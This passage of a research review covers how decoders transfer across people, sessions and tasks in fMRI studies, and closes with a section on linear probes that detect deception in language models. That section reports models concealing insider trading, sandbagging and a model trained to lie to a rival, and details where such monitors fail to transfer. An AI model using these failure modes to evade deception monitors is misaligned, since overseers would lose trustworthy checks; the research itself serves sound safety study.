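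*MindAligner* (Dai, Yao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the decoder unchanged and learns a linear map from the new person's voxels to those of the person the decoder was trained on, again from one hour of recordings with known pictures. Because the two people saw different photographs, the method pairs similar ones and adds a correction computed from the difference between their CLIP embeddings. In a test on one pair of people, when the map was trained only to make the decoder's output correct, CLIP matched a reconstruction to the right one of two photographs only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 82% when the map was also trained to reproduce the original person's brain activity. An hour of labels was apparently too little to learn a good map from the decoder's output alone, without also matching brain activity.

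*Duala* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the MindEye2 decoder and retrains the input layer along with some small added adapters. It also pushes the new person's responses to form the same arrangement of categories as in the earlier people, so that buses and clocks end up far apart in the new person if they are far apart in the group.

The table gives averages over the same four people, each treated in turn as the new person with one hour of data. The first test measures how often the decoder finds the right photograph for a given brain response, and the second measures how often it finds the right response for a given photograph. Such tests usually have 300 candidates, so random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

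| Method | Parameters fitted to the new person | Right photograph found | Right response found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotti and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 79.0% | 57.4% |
| Dai and colleagues | 139 million | 79.0% | 75.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 69 million | 84.5% | 81.1% |

With all 40 hours of a person's data, MindEye2 scores over 98% on both tests. One hour is therefore enough for a useful decoder, but a less accurate one. These scores are averages, and accuracy varies widely between people. With one hour of data, MindEye2 finds the right photograph 94% of the time for one person and 64% for another.

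The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears in the table. Researchers have repeatedly tested methods on the same four people and 1,000 photographs, so some of the progress may be specific to those people and photographs. Li and colleagues also tried several weights for their added training terms on one of the four test people and kept the ones that worked best.

The table doesn't show how well a decoder trained only on the new person's hour of data would have done. Thual, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for videos and still images in *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment*. They aligned a left-out person's responses with those of the people who had supplied the training data. This functional alignment beat training on the left-out person's data alone when that person had given less than 100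 minutes of data. Their decoder ranked candidate stimuli by how well they fitted a brain response, and functional alignment halved the median rank of the correct stimulus compared with anatomical alignment.

The 100 minutes give a rough measure, in scanning time, of how much individual differences matter, which the 2011 hyperalignment study couldn't provide. The comparison by Thual and colleagues suggests that other people's data help when there is little data from the person being decoded, and that the advantage disappears after about an hour and a half of that person's data. The exact figure presumably depends on the stimuli, the scanner and the number of other people.

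### Moving a decoder without labels or shared pictures

Jassim, Bosch and colleagues came closer to strict transfer in *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026). They trained a separate neural network, called an encoder, on each of four people's recordings. Each encoder receives the brain's response to a photograph, with some regions hidden, and predicts its own representation of the response to another showing of the same photograph. Noise differs between the two showings, so the encoder can succeed only by representing what the photograph evoked. The researchers need to know which recordings belong to the same photograph, but the encoder never receives the photograph or a description of it.

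They then looked for a rotation between two people's encoders in each region of cortex. The two people share no training photographs, so the method finds the rotations by matching clusters of responses, as in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*. Finally, they moved a decoding head, which turns an encoder's output into a caption or a picture, from one person to another without retraining it.

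The figures below are for heads that used only the visual regions. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions. The last column is for heads tested on responses from the wrong trials.

| Test | Own head | Another person's head, aligned | Another person's head, not aligned | Wrong trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score | 0.674 | 0.453 | 0.000 | 0.061 |
| Reconstruction matched to the right one of two photographs | 93.0% | 84.0% | 52.1% | 49.8% |
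| Right photograph found among 300 | 97.2% | 62.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

When moved from one person to another, the decoder head kept 64% of its margin over uninformative responses on captions, 79% on the easy choice between two photographs and 64% on the hard choice among 300. The method used no information about which responses corresponded in the two people.

The collapse without alignment is less remarkable, because separately trained networks, like separately fitted SRMs, don't share axes. That column mainly shows that an alignment step is necessary. A more informative control applied the same matching procedure to the recordings themselves, after reducing their dimensions. The task was to use one person's response to a photograph to find another person's response to the same photograph among 1,000. The correct response ranked 429th on average, compared with about 500th for guessing and seventh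 or eighth with the encoders. The recordings evidently contain the common structure, but this procedure can't recover it until an encoder has removed most of the noise.

The method still relies partly on anatomy. Jassim and colleagues first placed every brain on a standard surface and divided it into the same 500 regions, and each rotation connects a region with its anatomical counterpart. More importantly, each of the four people had spent 40 sessions in the scanner, and the researchers have not yet shown that the method works for a new person with one hour of data. For such a person, MindEye2 and its successors are the practical choice. The advantage of Jassim and colleagues' method is that it could combine existing datasets whose participants saw different pictures.

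Their results also show that some measures of picture quality can be misleading. On a common index of structural similarity, reconstructions from real brain responses scored 0.353, and those made after replacing every response with zeros scored 0.350. An image generator produces plausible photographs whatever input it receives, so a test that requires choosing the right photograph from many is more trustworthy.

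### Decoding language

In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues described a continuous language decoder that turns fMRI recordings into a rough paraphrase of the story a person is hearing. Each person had to listen to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner to train their decoder. Decoders trained on other people's anatomically aligned data performed barely above chance.

In 2025, Tang and Huth trained the decoder on other people and used functional alignment to apply it to a new person, without retraining it on that person's responses to language. The new person needed to provide only about an hour of recordings. The decoder's output was related in meaning to the story, which is a much lower standard than reproducing what the person heard. This was true even when the alignment data came from films without speech. Being able to use such films matters for people who have trouble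 understanding speech after a brain injury, because they may not be able to provide the usual training data.

### Does alignment invent similarity or erase differences?

Researchers fit an alignment by making people's responses agree, so the agreement could be an artifact. This is partly true of correlations, which improve even with purely anatomical transport plans. Decoding results are much harder to explain this way, because blur and fitted noise don't help a classifier name the category of a picture that wasn't used in the alignment, especially when the alignment data came from a different task. The design of Bazeille and colleagues therefore matters more than the size of any one improvement.

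Tests like these can't show whether alignment erases real differences, and erasing them may even improve the results. For example, one person's fear of dogs might add something to their response to a picture of a dog. A map that discards this addition makes the response more like everyone else's, so a decoder for "dog" trained on other people becomes more accurate.

Removing the fear doesn't harm a decoder that only has to name the animal, but it would ruin one meant to detect fear. Researchers can check whether alignment removes such differences by predicting something on which people differ, with and without alignment. The two such tests described earlier gave different results. Hyperalignment made people's intelligence easier to predict from their connectivity, while the shared response that an SRM found across listeners contained almost no information about how each of them had interpreted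 a story. A transport plan with a lot of blur could also lose individual differences, because it removes fine detail that may be specific to one person.

Li and colleagues found weak evidence that forcing a match between people can also hurt ordinary decoding. When they gave five times as much weight to matching the group's arrangement of categories, the rate of finding the right photograph fell from 94.8% to 94.5%, and the rate of finding the right response from 91.2% to 90.9%. They interpret this as too much pressure to match the group, but the drops are tiny and come from one person, so they could be noise.

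Large weights in an alignment map are poor evidence of where people differ. Dai and colleagues summed the absolute weights that their map gives to each voxel. The sums were larger in higher visual areas, such as those for faces and scenes, than in early visual cortex, so the researchers concluded that people differ more in the higher areas. This may be true, but each voxel would need a weight of 1 even if two people's voxels corresponded perfectly, and a voxel can also receive large weights because its signal is weak or because the decoder relies on it. Li and colleagues computed the same quantity from the input layer of a decoder trained on the full dataset. They found high values in early visual cortex as well, and took them as a sign of specialized function rather than of differences between people.

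## Tests in the same brain on another day, task or kind of stimulus

A decoder can also fail on the person whose data trained it if that person is scanned on another day or does something else in the scanner. The layout of the brain is the same, so the cause must lie in the recording, in the brain's activity, or in something the decoder learned that held only under the training conditions.

### A year of scans of the same eight people

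An fMRI decoder can still work in a later session. In 2003, David Cox and Robert Savoy trained classifiers on people's responses to pictures of objects, and the classifiers identified the kind of object above chance in a later session. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (Roth and Merriam, 2023) tests for slower changes in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. It uses 30 sessions from each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, spread over about a year.

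Nobody saw any photograph more than three times, which is too few to compare responses to it across 30 sessions. Roth and Merriam therefore used an encoding model, which does the reverse of a decoder and predicts a voxel's response from the picture. The model weights 58 measurements of the part of the picture that the voxel responds to, such as the amount of fine vertical detail. The researchers fitted the weights to one session and used them to predict the responses in every other session.

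In all eight people, the predictions got worse as the number of sessions in between increased. Predictions for the very next session showed no significant decline over the year, so growing noise is an unlikely explanation. The researchers measured the quality of the predictions as

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the measured response to a picture, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average response in the test session. When they used the correlation between ŷ and y instead, there was no decline.

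A shift in a voxel's baseline can explain why the two measures differ. Suppose the baseline rises by d between sessions and nothing else changes. Every prediction is then too low by d, which reduces R² by d²/σ², where σ² is the variance of the responses. A rise of half a standard deviation lowers R² by 0.25 but doesn't change the correlation. The decline in R² disappeared when Roth and Merriam subtracted each voxel's average response in each session. The voxels' baselines had drifted, while their preferences for particular features had stayed much the same.

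### What a shifting baseline does to a decoder

If the baselines of all the voxels change by a pattern δ, the score that a linear decoder gives to an image changes from f(x) to

f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ

where w·δ is the sum of each weight times the shift in its voxel. This is the same for every image in the session. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC within the session, nor the accuracy of a forced choice between two of its images. But accuracy against a fixed threshold can drop to chance.

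The decoder for the two-voxel brain answers "face" if x₁ − x₂ is positive and "house" otherwise. If the second voxel's baseline rises by 1.5 in a new session, a face produces (1, 1.5) and a house produces (0, 2.5), so the decoder answers "house" both times. Subtracting the session's average, (0.5, 2), changes these to (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the decoder gets both right again.

This correction needs no labels, but it assumes the two sessions contain a similar mix of stimuli. If the new session contained only faces, subtracting the average would reduce every face to (0, 0), which is on the boundary. The same problem would arise with a pain decoder if the patient were in pain throughout the scan.

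The baselines in V1 didn't all move together. They rose in some voxels while they fell in others, so the whole pattern for a given picture became less and less like the original. The dissimilarities between pictures, however, were as consistent across distant sessions as across neighboring ones. This is roughly what should happen if each session adds one fixed pattern to every response. (Roth and Merriam calculated both results from their model's simulated responses to 100 pictures, because the participants hadn't seen the same pictures in every session.)

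### Does the brain change, or the recording?

Roth and Merriam doubt that blood supply explains the drift. Other work has found that the shape of the blood response is stable over months, and if it did change, the responses would probably stretch or shrink rather than all shift by a constant. Roth and Merriam suggest that the drift may instead come from learning, a fall in arousal as people got used to the scanner, or random changes in neural activity.

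Eye movements are another possible explanation. The participants were supposed to look at the center of each picture, but the eye-tracking data aren't good enough to check whether they did. If someone's gaze wandered more over the months, a voxel would have responded to a different part of the picture even if the brain's code hadn't changed. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* also attributes some drift to changes in how an observer samples a picture.

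In 2017, Laura Driscoll and colleagues used a microscope to follow several hundred individual neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice for weeks as the mice ran through a virtual maze. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, the relation between the cells and the task was mostly stable within a day but changed greatly over weeks, although the population as a whole kept similar statistical properties. Decoders trained on one day did progressively worse on more distant days, even though the mice had already learned the maze almost perfectly.

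Even when behavior is stable, a change in recorded activity doesn't prove that the neurons changed, because the microscope could have moved slightly from day to day. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) imaged neurons in mouse V1 over several weeks and found that responses to striped patterns were highly stable, while responses to natural films drifted. Microscope movement should have disturbed both, so it is less plausible as a full explanation. The mice may still have watched the films differently on different days, so the neural code itself may not have changed. Either way, a decoder can pass a stability test with simple stimuli and still drift with richer ones.

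The mouse studies often find changes in what neurons respond to, whereas Roth and Merriam found only changes in baseline. Both findings could be right, because an fMRI voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If 100,000 neurons change independently, their average changes by only about 1/316 as much as a typical neuron does, but averaging does not reduce a change that all the neurons share. An fMRI decoder may therefore keep working after a reorganization that would make a single-neuron decoder fail.

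How often a decoder needs correcting depends on what drives the drift. If connections between neurons change at random, the expected distance from the original activity pattern grows with the square root of time, so it doubles when the interval quadruples. If experience pushes the pattern steadily in one direction, the distance grows in proportion to time. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites conflicting evidence on the role of experience. Smelling an odor every day halved the drift in the response to it, but in the hippocampus, experience seemed to make neurons' preferences for places less stable.

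### Realigning a decoder across days

Implanted electrodes lose some neurons and pick up others over time, which adds another difficulty. In 2020, Juan Gallego and colleagues published recordings from monkeys that had made the same reaching movements for up to two years. They reduced each day's recordings to a few signals that captured how the neurons varied together. Then they matched two days by finding the combinations of each day's signals that rose and fell most similarly during the same movements.

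A decoder that used the matched signals predicted the monkeys' movements reliably throughout the period, while a fixed decoder that used the recorded neurons' activity directly became much less accurate. Matching the signals this way is functional alignment applied across days instead of people, using repeated reaches instead of a film.

In the same year, Alan Degenhart and colleagues used a similar method while monkeys controlled a cursor with their brain activity. The method used the electrodes whose signals had stayed consistent to calculate a rotation, without data on where the monkey was trying to move the cursor. It restored good control after abrupt changes in the recordings.

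Both methods rely on the animal doing the same task on both days, so that the two sets of recordings contain corresponding activity.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review experiments that train a classifier under one condition and test it, unchanged, under another. For example, researchers might train a classifier to distinguish apples from bananas using brain activity recorded while a person looks at the fruit, then test it on activity recorded while the person touches the fruit. If it succeeds, the two conditions have some pattern of activity in common. Researchers also train a separate classifier for each condition, because a brain region can contain the information under both conditions but in different patterns.

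In 2008, Dinstein and colleagues seemed to find such a region using the game of rock, paper, scissors. They recorded brain activity while people made the three gestures and while people watched them being made. A classifier could tell the gestures apart in either condition from activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, but it failed when trained on one condition and tested on the other.

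Two years later, Oosterhof and colleagues succeeded at this kind of transfer in the same region with other actions. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that Oosterhof's team chose voxels better, by grouping neighbors along the cortex's folded surface. But in a later experiment, the transfer worked only when people saw the actions from the performer's viewpoint. The shared pattern therefore seems to be real but limited, and the 2008 failure was weak evidence against it.

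### Why transfer may work in only one direction

Oosterhof and colleagues also asked people to perform or imagine two hand actions. A classifier trained on imagined actions could identify performed ones, but not the other way round. Kaplan and colleagues treat such asymmetries as an open problem.

A small example shows one way they can arise. Suppose voxel 1 responds differently to two actions only when the person performs them, while voxel 2's responses differ equally whether the person performs or imagines them. Relative to baseline, the two actions produce average responses of (3, 1) and (−3, −1) when performed, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) when imagined. Each voxel also has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear decoder for performed actions gives the voxels weights of 3 and 1, and the best one for imagined actions gives them weights of 0 and 1.

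| Training data | Accuracy on performed actions | Accuracy on imagined actions |
|---|---|---|
| Performed actions | 99.9% | 62% |
| Imagined actions | 84% | 84% |

The decoder trained on performed actions relies mostly on voxel 1, which carries only noise during imagery. With 40 test trials, an accuracy of 62% means about 25 correct answers, and random guessing would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. A researcher could easily conclude that performed and imagined actions share no pattern, even though voxel 2 responds the same way in both.

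Selecting voxels by how well they distinguish performed actions would make this worse, because it might remove voxel 2. Kaplan and colleagues recommend choosing voxels that are active in both conditions and reporting the results for both directions, which also prevents researchers from reporting only the better one. They suspect a similar problem in a memory study by Rissman and colleagues, where classifiers failed to transfer between a task in which participants judged whether faces were old or new and one in which they judged the faces' gender. The classifiers used the whole brain and may have given little weight to the voxels that would have transferred.

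### What success and failure are evidence for

Cross-classification can succeed for the wrong reason. If one of two objects attracts more attention both when people see it and when they hear it, a classifier can tell the objects apart across the senses by detecting attention alone. Kaplan and colleagues consider such explanations less convincing when there are more than two classes and the classes differ in several ways. With six objects, attention would have to differ consistently among all six to explain perfect transfer, though differences among only some of them could still raise accuracy above chance.

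Transfer can also fail because the signal is weak, which may have happened when Nawa and Ando decoded good and bad memories. Kaplan and colleagues call the best accuracy within a condition a "soft ceiling" for accuracy across conditions. A difference in baseline between the conditions can also cause failure, but subtracting each condition's average would correct it, as it does for sessions.

A failure to generalize between conditions would therefore be most persuasive if the classifier had high accuracy within both conditions, there were enough test trials to detect a small effect, and accuracy between conditions was at chance in both directions after centering. Even then, it would show only that the chosen classifier found no common pattern in the chosen voxels.

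### Seeing and imagining

Many experiments have found transfer between seeing and imagining. In the studies that Kaplan and colleagues review, the region where it works depends on what people imagine:

| Study | What people saw and imagined | Where transfer worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stokes and colleagues (2009) | The letters X and O | Lateral occipital complex, which responds to the shapes of objects |
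| Reddy and colleagues (2010) | Tools, food, faces and buildings | Ventral temporal cortex, but not early visual areas |
| Cichy and colleagues (2012), category | Kinds of object | High-level visual areas only |
| Cichy and colleagues (2012), location | Objects in different places | High-level and early visual areas |
| Albers and colleagues (2013) | Fine striped patterns | Early visual cortex |

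The experiments on location and stripes suggest that imagery reactivates early visual cortex in the way that seeing does. The failure in that area in the study by Reddy and colleagues probably reflects the choice of categories rather than a general difference between perception and imagery. Early visual cortex responds to where edges are and how they are oriented, so its responses to two different buildings may have nothing in common, whether the buildings are seen or imagined.

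In 2013, Horikawa and colleagues found that when people dreamed about a kind of object while falling asleep, activity in their higher visual areas resembled the activity evoked by seeing that kind of object. These results show that the patterns overlap, but they don't show that a decoder trained on pictures would be accurate enough for practical use on imagery, because beating chance is a much lower standard than matching a decoder trained on imagery.

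### Pleasant and unpleasant experiences

A decoder for what someone wants or enjoys has to work for many different objects. *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the brain represents valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something feels) in the same way for sights and tastes. In a single visit, sixteen people viewed 128 pictures and tasted sweet, sour, salty, bitter and neutral liquids. They rated how positive and how negative each picture and liquid felt.

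The researchers correlated the brain's activity patterns between trials and checked whether trials with similar ratings had similar patterns. They did not train an ordinary classifier.

| Region | Valence of pictures | Valence of tastes | Same pattern for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | No | No | – |
| Ventral temporal cortex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

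Ventral temporal cortex thus contained information about valence for both senses, but in patterns that didn't match. The region in the 2008 study of gestures showed a similar mismatch. A finer search found a pattern common to both senses in medial and lateral orbitofrontal cortex and in midcingulate cortex, while part of the insula represented valence only for tastes.

Arousal is a nuisance variable here, because both delicious and disgusting things are exciting. About three quarters of the orbitofrontal areas that were sensitive to valence became more active with both positive and negative feelings, so a decoder that used average activity would confuse the two. But the detailed patterns differed most between pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which arousal alone can't explain. The effect of the rating task is harder to rule out. People rated the pictures and tastes on the same scales,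 and thinking about the coming rating might produce a pattern common to both.

Chikazoe and colleagues also tested whether a person's activity for a stimulus matched the estimate from everyone else's activity for that stimulus better than the estimate for a different one. Chance was 50%. Comparisons using ventral temporal cortex were correct for the picture 80.1% of the time. Those using orbitofrontal cortex were correct for its valence only 55.6% of the time, and about 54% when the other people's data came from the other sense. The valence results are reliable but weak. The method also sorted each person's trials by that person's own ratings, so it can't be used as a decoder for someone who hasn't rated the stimuli.

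*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* provides further evidence of a common code for feelings in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the medial orbitofrontal region. Whether people followed changes in facial expressions or in language, the signal there depended on the direction of the change along two axes, valence and arousal.

### The value of different rewards

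Chikazoe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on how much people would pay for food, sums of money and small consumer goods. Researchers in that experiment trained a classifier to distinguish high bids from low ones in one category and tested it on another. In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the classifier worked for all six combinations of training and test category. In medial orbitofrontal cortex, one area represented the value of food and another the value of goods, but neither pattern transferred to other categories.

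A bid of zero didn't require a button press in that experiment, so the classifier might have detected preparation for a movement. It still transferred when the zero bids were excluded, but only at a looser statistical threshold. The classifier also transferred in older recordings where people had to press a button on every trial, which is better evidence.

In *Value signals in the prefrontal cortex predict individual preferences across reward categories*, Gross, Woelbert and colleagues asked people to imagine how much they would enjoy snacks and activities such as playing sports or going out for drinks. Classifiers trained on prefrontal activity for the snacks predicted preferences among the activities, and vice versa. The researchers could also predict preferences across people.

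In experiments that use only rewards, a decoder for attention would look like a decoder for value, because the things people want most also hold their attention. The experiment on tastes and pictures avoids this problem by including unpleasant stimuli. A rotting carcass, for example, attracts attention, but nobody wants it. The experiments also disagree somewhat about where the brain uses a common pattern for value. Medial orbitofrontal cortex had one for pictures and tastes but separate patterns for food and goods. These may be different signals, since tasting a liquid isn't the same as deciding what to pay for a snack.

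A signal can even persist when both the people and the task change. *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures* describes classifiers that distinguished familiar from unfamiliar faces across two experiments with different participants, stimuli and tasks. The same caution applies here, because familiar faces may attract more attention than strangers' faces.

### Why alignment between people doesn't fix a change of task

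Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, compared the effects of new people and new material. They used a language model's activations for each word of a podcast, a film or a set of stories to predict people's brain responses. The predictions needed only 1 to 3% of the dimensions. The dimensions found in one group of people worked nearly as well for a new person who heard the same material, but less well in another dataset.

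The loss between datasets tended to be greater when the activations varied along different directions in the two sets of material (r = 0.58). This suggests that the change of material caused part of the loss, though the datasets also differed in their participants and recording methods. The correlation's 184 points come from only three datasets, so they are far from independent. Paris and Finn also refitted the final step to each new brain, which makes their test easier than applying a fixed decoder to a new brain.

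Better alignment between people can't remove a loss caused by the task. Suppose a decoder f, trained while person A looked at pictures, fails when A imagines them. Let x be A's pattern for an imagined face and y the pattern for the same imagined face in person B. A perfect alignment R turns y into x, so

f(yR) = f(x)

and the decoder gives B the same wrong answer that it gives A. The alignment has removed the difference between the people and left the difference between seeing and imagining untouched.

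A researcher could instead align the two tasks within one person, by treating seeing and imagining as two brains. Bazeille and colleagues tested intra-subject alignment, which is based on a related idea. But the researcher would need to know which imagined picture corresponds to which seen one, and could use that information to train a new decoder for imagery directly.

If the only pictures are of a face and a house, such an alignment may rotate the imagined patterns onto the seen ones even if the brain uses unrelated codes for seeing and imagining. The decoder's success would therefore show only that the two imagined patterns differ. To find out whether the two tasks share a structure, the researcher would have to learn the rotation from some pictures and test it on imagined pictures of other kinds.

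## Tests of probes in language models when the context changes

When a probe fails on new prompts to the same language model, different axes can't be the reason, because the model hasn't changed. That leaves the other three causes of failure in brain decoders: covariate shift, a different code and shortcut learning.

Deception probes are a good test case because they are meant to detect something close to an intention. A model that writes a false sentence may have the facts wrong, be playing a role or be misleading someone, and readers often can't tell which from the sentence alone.

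### How a deception probe is built

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, introduced the usual design in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researcher takes a simple statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and feeds it to the model twice as if the model had written it. The researcher puts instructions to pretend to be an honest person before one copy and instructions to pretend to be a deceptive person before the other.

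Software records the activations at one chosen layer for every token (a word or part of a word) in the statement except the last five. The recording therefore ends around "The blue whale is the", before the statement becomes true or false. Logistic regression then fits a linear classifier that estimates the probability that a given instruction came before the statement. To score a new response, the researcher averages over its tokens.

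The Apollo probe transferred to situations very different from its training data. It scored above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities (sandbagging). This is the best evidence that such a probe can pick up something general about deception, but the probe sometimes flagged honest responses too.

Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model than Apollo's, and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was only 0.689, and individual scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough to separate honest from deceptive responses in those datasets, but the default probe read the wrong direction. (The near-perfect probes may have relied on peculiarities of each dataset,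 so they don't prove that the model represents deception clearly.)

### When the label fits more than one thing

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. Probes scored at least 0.998 on held-out questions at every size. However, in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. For the largest model, the probe scored 1.000 on the test examples where the model had lied and 0.998 on those where it had been told to lie but answered correctly.

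So the probe detected that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it then lied. Kumar suggests that such a probe could still flag an intention to deceive. But a monitor is most needed when a model deceives without being told to, and these data can't show whether the probe would work then.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should give the true number to an ally and the other number to a rival. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret number, using only conversations with allies.

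| Listener | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The two columns are identical in the ally rows, so a probe trained on them could be reading either the secret or the required answer. The rival rows can distinguish these possibilities because their labels are reversed. If the probe's AUROC for the secret number is a on rival trials, its AUROC for the required answer must be 1 − a.

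Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the secret number on rival trials. But a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the number in a form that a probe could read.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The probe may also have detected a copy of the number from the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Still, the experiment shows that an AUROC far below 0.5 doesn't mean the information is gone, since someone who knew to reverse the probe's scores could recover it.

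Jayabahu also tested changes of wording in the same paper, with more encouraging results, by giving Llama 3.1 8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. A probe trained on ally conversations under one version, then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rivals under the other 14. New probes trained on ally conversations under each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000. In one case the old probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080, although both were perfect on allies, so testing them on honest conversations in the new context would not have shown which to trust.

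### From one kind of deception to another

Kumar also tested transfer between three kinds of deception, drawn from the factual questions, role-play in which a character deceives, and MASK, a benchmark that records when a model contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. The table gives the AUROC for two of the four model sizes.

| Model | Trained on | Factual lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
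|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Factual lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 4B | Role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| 4B | Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| 27B | Factual lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| 27B | Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| 27B | Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

The role-play probe transferred fairly well in the smaller model, but probes trained on the other two datasets performed at chance on role-play. Brain decoders show the same kind of asymmetry between performed and imagined actions.

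A probe may also fail because it reads a layer that suits its training data but not the test data. Kumar checked this in the two largest models by retraining each probe at the best layer for the test data, and the average score fell slightly. (The averages in this analysis don't match the transfer table. For the 27B model they start from 0.60, while the table gives 0.42. Transfer is poor by either figure.)

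These experiments were part of a test of four hypotheses about how models encode deception: as a single direction in the activations, as a space of several dimensions, as a cone that opens to one side, or just as a by-product of the model's uncertainty about the next word. The last is the easiest to dismiss, because the probe's scores had a correlation of at most 0.454 with this uncertainty, and removing its influence lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. The test of the cone was inconclusive.

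Kumar rejects the idea that deception is represented along a single direction, partly because a probe limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components scored above 0.90. This is a poor argument because the first component is the direction along which activations vary most, which need not be the direction of deception. Every linear probe, including those that scored 0.998, projects activations onto a single direction given by its weights.

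The failures to transfer are better evidence against a single direction, but the three kinds of deception could still share one. Each dataset may add its own cues, and the probe may fail to transfer because it puts too much weight on them.

Suppose that in role-play, deceptive and honest responses differ by 2 units on one component and by 1 unit on another, and that each component has independent bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe gives the components weights of 2 and 1 and has an AUROC of 0.94. In a new setting, the first difference becomes −1 because it reflected something about role-play, while the second is still 1. The difference in the probe's score is then

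2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1

and its AUROC falls to 0.38. A probe that used only the second component would score 0.76 in both settings. But nothing in the role-play data would lead a researcher to choose it, because it does worse there.

### Selecting what carries over

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such components in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe on role-play data and tested it on three other datasets. Then they split the role-play activations into principal components, kept the first 100 and searched for a small subset on which a role-play probe would transfer well.

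| Training data and components | Insider Trading Report | Insider Trading Confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with labels from the test dataset | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| The test dataset itself, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

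When labels from the test dataset were used to choose components, a probe with just 8 to 15 of them came close to one trained on that dataset, even though its weights always came from the role-play probe. This is good evidence that these datasets share part of the code for deception and that an ordinary probe obscures it with other cues. A probe limited to the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred only about as well as the full one.

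The second row of the table matters more in practice, because someone who has labels for the new situation could just train a new probe. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The language model described the contrast and rated how likely that contrast was to hold elsewhere. The 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for Insider Trading Report, but only 25% for Sandbagging. The full probe already did well on Insider Trading Confirm, so that dataset is a weak test of the method. These results all come from one model and one training dataset.

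Natarajan and colleagues changed the training instructions instead. They wrote pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and other pairs that varied the wording. The probe that did best on a small validation set had an average AUROC of 0.721 across the ten datasets, only 0.032 above the default. When they picked the best type of deception for each dataset after testing, the average was 0.797, which was 0.108 above the default.

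The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the best probe. The best of 16 scores will usually look good even if the scores differ only by chance. To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random guess, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

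They also generated test data for each type, so they knew in advance which probe should suit it. The matched probe beat the default for 12 of the 16 types but was among the best three for only eight. Matching instructions to the expected kind of deception therefore seems worthwhile, but it is less reliable than the 0.108 suggests and requires knowing what kind to expect.

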